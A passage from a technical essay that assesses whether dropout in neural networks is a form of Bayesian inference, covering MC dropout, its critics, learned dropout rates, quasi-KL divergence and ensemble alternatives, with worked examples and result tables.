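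3. That average runs over every possible mask, which is far too many to compute. Draw one mask for each example instead, which gives the right value on average. Dropout already does this.
4. Give each weight a normal prior with mean zero and variance s². The KL term is then approximately a constant plus k‖M‖²/(2s²), where k is the probability of keeping a unit. This is weight decay.

Changing the sign and dividing by the number of examples N gives

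average loss with dropout + k‖M‖² / (2Ns²)

Engineers who combine dropout with weight decay already minimise an objective of this form, although the weight decay coefficient should fall as N grows, as in the MAP reading.

The practical novelty is in how the trained network makes predictions. A Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior, so the engineer leaves dropout on, runs the same input through the network many times with different masks, and averages the outputs. The variance of those outputs, plus the variance of the noise in the data, estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Gal and Ghahramani call this *MC dropout*, after Monte Carlo methods, which estimate averages from random draws. They acknowledge that other researchers had already averaged over masks, but they gave a reason to treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Engineers could use this measure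 with networks they had already trained.

### What the uncertainty estimates could do

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii and used them to predict levels far beyond the period of the data. With dropout switched off, the network predicted a value that made no sense, with high confidence. With dropout left on, the average prediction was still wrong, but the predictions varied enough to show that it was unreliable. In another test, they rotated a picture of the digit 1 in steps. The network classified it as a 1 in the first five pictures, a 5 in the next two and a 7 in the last five. For the pictures in the middle, the probability it gave to the chosen digit could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which units dropout removed.

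They also compared MC dropout on ten standard datasets with two methods designed for Bayesian neural networks: an older form of variational inference and *probabilistic backpropagation*. The table gives the average log-likelihood of new examples for four of the datasets. Higher is better, and overconfident mistakes lower the score.

| Dataset | Examples | Older variational method | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout |
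| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yacht resistance | 308 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Release years of songs | 515,345 | −3.622 | −3.603 | −3.588 |

MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. That is impressive for a method that needs no special training, but dropout wasn't responsible for the whole lead. When Gal and Ghahramani repeated the Boston experiment without dropout, they got a log-likelihood of −2.59, about the same as for probabilistic backpropagation. They had also used held-out data to tune the assumed noise level, which directly affects the log-likelihood.

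Their last experiment used the uncertainty to make decisions. A simulated agent moved around a flat world, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. It chose its actions by Thompson sampling, drawing a new mask before each action and taking the action the thinned network rated highest. After an initial random period, it reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by occasionally acting at random took 175 batches. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still making random moves instead of using what it had learned.

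The Bayesian reading also led to a better way of using dropout in image networks. Engineers had mostly avoided dropout after convolutional layers because it made test results worse. Gal and Ghahramani traced the problem to the usual shortcut of scaling down the weights at test time. When they instead averaged the predictions from 50 random dropout passes, using dropout after every layer improved accuracy.

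### The spread doesn't shrink with more data

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but dropout's randomness comes from a rate fixed before training.

Suppose the smallest possible network has an input that is always 1 and a single weight w whose true value is 1. Learning w is the same problem as the repeated measurement in the weight-decay example, with the noise variance and prior variance both equal to 1. If N measurements average exactly 1, the exact posterior has a mean of N/(N + 1), as before, and a standard deviation of 1/√(N + 1), so it concentrates around the true value as N grows.

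With dropout at a keep-probability of 0.5, half of the draws set the weight to 0 and the other half leave it at some value m. Training can't improve the draws at 0, so only the other draws determine the best m, and the objective is lowest at m = N/(N + 1). The dropout distribution therefore puts equal probability on 0 and a number close to 1. Its mean is about 0.5, half the true value, and its standard deviation is also about 0.5.

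| Measurements | Spread of exact posterior | Dropout spread, keep-probability 0.5 | Dropout spread, learned rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | below 0.0000000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | effectively 0 |

With a fixed rate, the spread even grows slightly as data arrive.

A single weight is an extreme case, because a wide network averages over many masked units. Suppose the network receives 100 copies of the same input, each with its own weight and mask. The dropout spread of the prediction falls to 0.10, which happens to match the spread of the exact posterior at 100 measurements. At 10,000 measurements the dropout spread is still 0.10, ten times too wide, because it depends on the width of the network rather than the number of measurements.

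Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), prove a general version. Copying every example in a dataset any number of times changes neither the average loss nor the dropout distribution. They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, but it means that an agent can't use dropout to distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones. This plausibly explains why Gal and Ghahramani's agent never settled down. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), which uses dropout this way, also warns that the uncertainty is effectively "fixed in advance" by the dropout rate.

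### Learning the rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept the point and call the behaviour at a fixed rate a "degeneracy". They instead learn the rate during training. The variational objective includes the entropy of the masks, which engineers can ignore when the rate is fixed. This entropy is greatest when each unit has an even chance of staying on, so it pushes the rate towards 0.5, while the log-likelihood pushes it towards zero, more strongly as the amount of data grows. Ordinary gradient methods can't adjust the dropout probability when every mask entry is either 0 or 1, so they replace each entry with a number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

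They tested this on points scattered around a straight line, using three layers of 1,024 units. With ten points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, the rates fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, and so did the network's uncertainty about the line, though the 0.2 to 0.4 range applies only to the rates. A network that labelled every pixel in photographs of road scenes was scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions. It scored 67.4 with learned rates, 67.2 with a hand-tuned rate and 65.8 without dropout. The gain over hand-tuning is small, but one training run replaces a search over many rates. On nine regression datasets, the best version with learned rates had nearly the same average rank for log-likelihood as ordinary dropout (2.44 against 2.56).

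A learned rate does make the spread shrink, but not necessarily by the right amount. The last column of the table applies the objective from *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, to the one-weight network. With ten measurements, the best dropout rate is about 1%, and the spread is less than a third of what it should be. With 100 measurements, the best rate is below one in 10²¹, and the spread is practically zero, although the data determine the weight only to within 0.1. This happens because the dropout distribution has only two values, 0 and m. Once the data rule out 0, the only way to stop drawing it is to stop using dropout, which leaves no spread to represent the remaining uncertainty.

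*Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero as data accumulate, so the learned distribution does converge to the right answer. It also reports mixed results from tuning the rate. In some networks, the rates with a better variational objective also gave better predictions. In another, which assumed noisier data, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, although the network without dropout predicted better. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learning the rate helps in the long run, but point out that it doesn't guarantee how close the result is to exact inference.

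### An infinite penalty

The fourth step of the derivation has a more basic problem. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows that KL(q, prior) is infinite. (Ghahramani also co-wrote the original reading.) In the one-weight network, q puts all its probability on 0 and m, but a normal prior gives any single point zero probability. The penalty is therefore infinite for every m, and the objective can't favour one value over another.

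Gal and Ghahramani had suggested replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution. The penalty is then finite, but it depends on how narrow the distributions are. With m = 1 in the one-weight network, the penalty is 3.7 for a width of 0.01, 6.0 for a width of 0.001 and 12.9 for a width of one millionth. The difference in penalty between two values of m depends much less on the width. Moving m from 1 to 2 adds 0.75 at all three widths, the same amount that the weight-decay term adds.

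Hron and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. As the width shrinks, the KL divergence minus a growing constant approaches a fixed limit, and the constant is the same for all distributions of the same type. Gal's thesis had suggested another repair, replacing the prior with one on a fine grid of values, and the theorem shows that it leads to the same limit. They call the limit the *quasi-KL divergence*:

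QKL(q, prior) = average under q of [log q − log prior density]

where q gives the probabilities of the separate points. Minimising the quasi-KL divergence to the posterior gives the usual dropout training, so the repair doesn't require engineers to change their programs. In a test where the answer is easy to check, they approximated a normal distribution in many dimensions by one confined to fewer dimensions. The best approximation kept the directions with the most variation, as in principal component analysis, a standard method of summarising data.

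After the subtraction, however, the variational objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence, so it may be a poor guide for choosing between priors. Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why people who use MC dropout have to choose the prior's width by testing on held-out data.

The Bayesian reading of *Gaussian dropout* in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) has a worse problem. Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit by a random number close to 1 instead of switching it off, and the Bayesian reading gives each weight a prior density proportional to 1/|w|. Hron and colleagues explain that this prior was chosen because it is the only one that makes dropout the sole form of regularisation, with no shrinking of the weights. The prior was therefore chosen to reproduce the objective, which is what the independence test is meant to detect.

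The prior is also *improper*: its total probability is infinite. Some improper priors still lead to sensible posteriors, but *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) proves that this one generally doesn't. The density 1/|w| has an infinite integral near zero, and in ordinary networks the likelihood is still positive when a weight is zero, so the prior times the likelihood also has an infinite integral.

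Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights doesn't help, because the posterior then depends on the cut-offs. In an example from Hron and colleagues with one weight and one yes-or-no observation, the posterior mean of the weight is 15 if |w| must lie between e⁻⁵ and e⁵, and 1,101 if the limits are e⁻¹⁰ and e¹⁰. They conclude that people should regard this method as maximum likelihood with a penalty. It can still work well, and engineers can multiply the penalty by any constant, since the penalty no longer has to represent a prior.

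### A different model

MC dropout is popular in medical imaging, where doctors need to know how uncertain a prediction is. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a curve made from ten overlapping bumps with unknown heights, a problem simple enough to have an exact posterior. Masking the ten weights gives 1,024 possible curves, and the true curve wasn't among them. The dropout distribution therefore gave it zero probability, and the KL divergence of the exact posterior from the dropout distribution was infinite. The divergence was 3.2 for a simple normal approximation and 0.8 for the best one tested.

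They add that the dropout distribution has many peaks even when the exact posterior has only one. The masks produce these peaks at the fitted weights and at copies of those weights with some entries set to zero, so the peaks don't represent rival explanations of the data.

The zero probability is a less serious problem than it sounds, because a thousand draws from the exact posterior would almost certainly miss the true curve too, as would an ensemble of a thousand separately trained networks. In practice, the curves need to surround the true one at about the right distance. The point about the peaks is more serious because it concerns that distance. Masks can move a weight only to zero, however little doubt remains about its value.

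Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout belongs to a different model, in which every weight has an on/off switch and the prior gives each switch a fixed probability of being on. In this model, MC dropout finds a single best value for each weight, then draws the switches from their prior without updating them on the data. This explains why the spread doesn't shrink.

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) works out a similar idea in more detail. Multiplying a weight that has a normal prior by random noise gives a product whose prior is a mixture of normal distributions of different widths. With on/off noise, this prior is a spike at zero plus a normal distribution. Noise on a unit affects all the weights attached to it together, as in *automatic relevance determination*, an established prior for identifying unnecessary inputs. The paper shows that dropout training maximises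 a lower bound on the MAP objective for this prior, and it extends the prior so that inference can determine how many layers a network needs.

A fixed dropout rate makes sense under this reading, because a prior shouldn't depend on how much data someone later collects. But this reading leads to a single best set of weights, so it gives no reason to treat the spread of masked predictions as posterior uncertainty. The random masks therefore represent different things in two Bayesian readings of the same training procedure.

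### Dropout as a penalty that adapts to the data

It's also possible to explain dropout without a posterior. In linear regression, we can work out the average squared error over all masks. If w is the average value of a weight, dropout adds the penalty

[(1 − k)/k] × w² × (sum of the squared inputs for that weight)

In the one-weight network with k = 0.5, the error term is N(1 − w)² and the penalty is Nw². Their sum is smallest at w = 0.5, so the average dropout prediction is only half the true value. Both terms grow in proportion to N, so more data does not weaken the penalty's influence as it would a prior's. *Deep Insights* replies that the extra term comes from averaging the log-likelihood over q, not from the prior. That is algebraically correct, but it means the strongest regularisation in this example comes from the choice of approximation rather than from anything the engineer believed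 about the weight.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the calculation to a class of models that includes logistic regression. To a first approximation, dropout is a squared penalty applied after rescaling each feature according to how much information the data contain about its weight. In the linear formula, a word that appears in few documents has a small sum of squares, so dropout penalises its weight lightly. This is useful if some rare words are very informative.

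Two years before Gal and Ghahramani's paper, Wager and colleagues also got a new method from their account of dropout, which doesn't involve a posterior. They used unlabelled documents to work out a better penalty, which consistently improved on ordinary dropout in classifying documents and gave the best results at the time on a collection of film reviews.

### Ensembles

The main alternative to MC dropout for estimating uncertainty is an *ensemble*, a handful of networks trained separately and compared. Weiss and Tonella (2022) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* that ensembles work well in practice but take a lot of computation and storage, because each member is a complete network. They also report that MC dropout adds almost no computation to training and is the fastest approximation to a Bayesian neural network, although every prediction requires many passes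 through the network.

Osband and colleagues propose an ensemble with a better claim to be Bayesian. Each network trains on measurements with fresh random noise added, and its prediction is its own output plus that of a second, random network that never changes. For linear models with normal noise, they prove that the members are exact draws from the posterior. In the one-weight network, the members have the correct spread of 1/√(N + 1). This result depends on both the added noise and the random networks. An ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only in their starting weights, can also fail on this problem because all its members would reach the same value and the spread would be zero.

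MC dropout also requires a network trained with dropout. Google, for example, pretrained its large language model PaLM (2022) without dropout and usually added it for fine-tuning. Masking half the units of a network trained without dropout would produce thinned networks that nobody trained, and the derivation doesn't cover those.

### Useful with or without a posterior

Of the four tests, the Bayesian reading of dropout does best on consequence, though its record there is mixed. It correctly implied that averaging predictions over dropout masks would make dropout work after convolutional layers. It also implies that the spread of those predictions should narrow with more data, but with a fixed dropout rate it does not.

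This reading does less well on independence. Variational inference allows any convenient family of distributions, so q doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs, but the prior is the same doubtful Gaussian that weight decay needs, and Gal and Ghahramani chose the noise level by tuning. On exclusion, they remark that their derivation also covers other kinds of random noise, each with its own q, so it doesn't single out dropout as a good choice. Fidelity depends on how engineers make predictions. The training procedure matches the quasi-KL objective, but engineers who switch dropout off to make predictions aren't using the approximate posterior.

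Whether MC dropout is useful is a separate question that depends on the job. Weiss and Tonella consider a *supervisor*, a program that rejects a prediction when its uncertainty is above some threshold and, for instance, asks a person to decide. A supervisor works as long as uncertainty is higher where errors are more likely. If every spread is five times too large, the engineer can set the threshold five times higher. An agent that explores by Thompson sampling has no such threshold, so a spread that is too large causes needless random moves.

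But even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose a linear network has two inputs, only one of which is active in each example. The first has been active 10,000 times and the second 10 times, and both true weights are 1. The exact posterior has a spread of 0.01 for the first weight and 0.30 for the second. With a keep-probability of 0.5, the dropout spreads are 0.50 and 0.45, so a supervisor would trust the network slightly more on the input that has rarely been active. An engineer using MC dropout this way should therefore check on new data, including rare kinds of input, that predictions with large spreads are wrong more often than those with small spreads.
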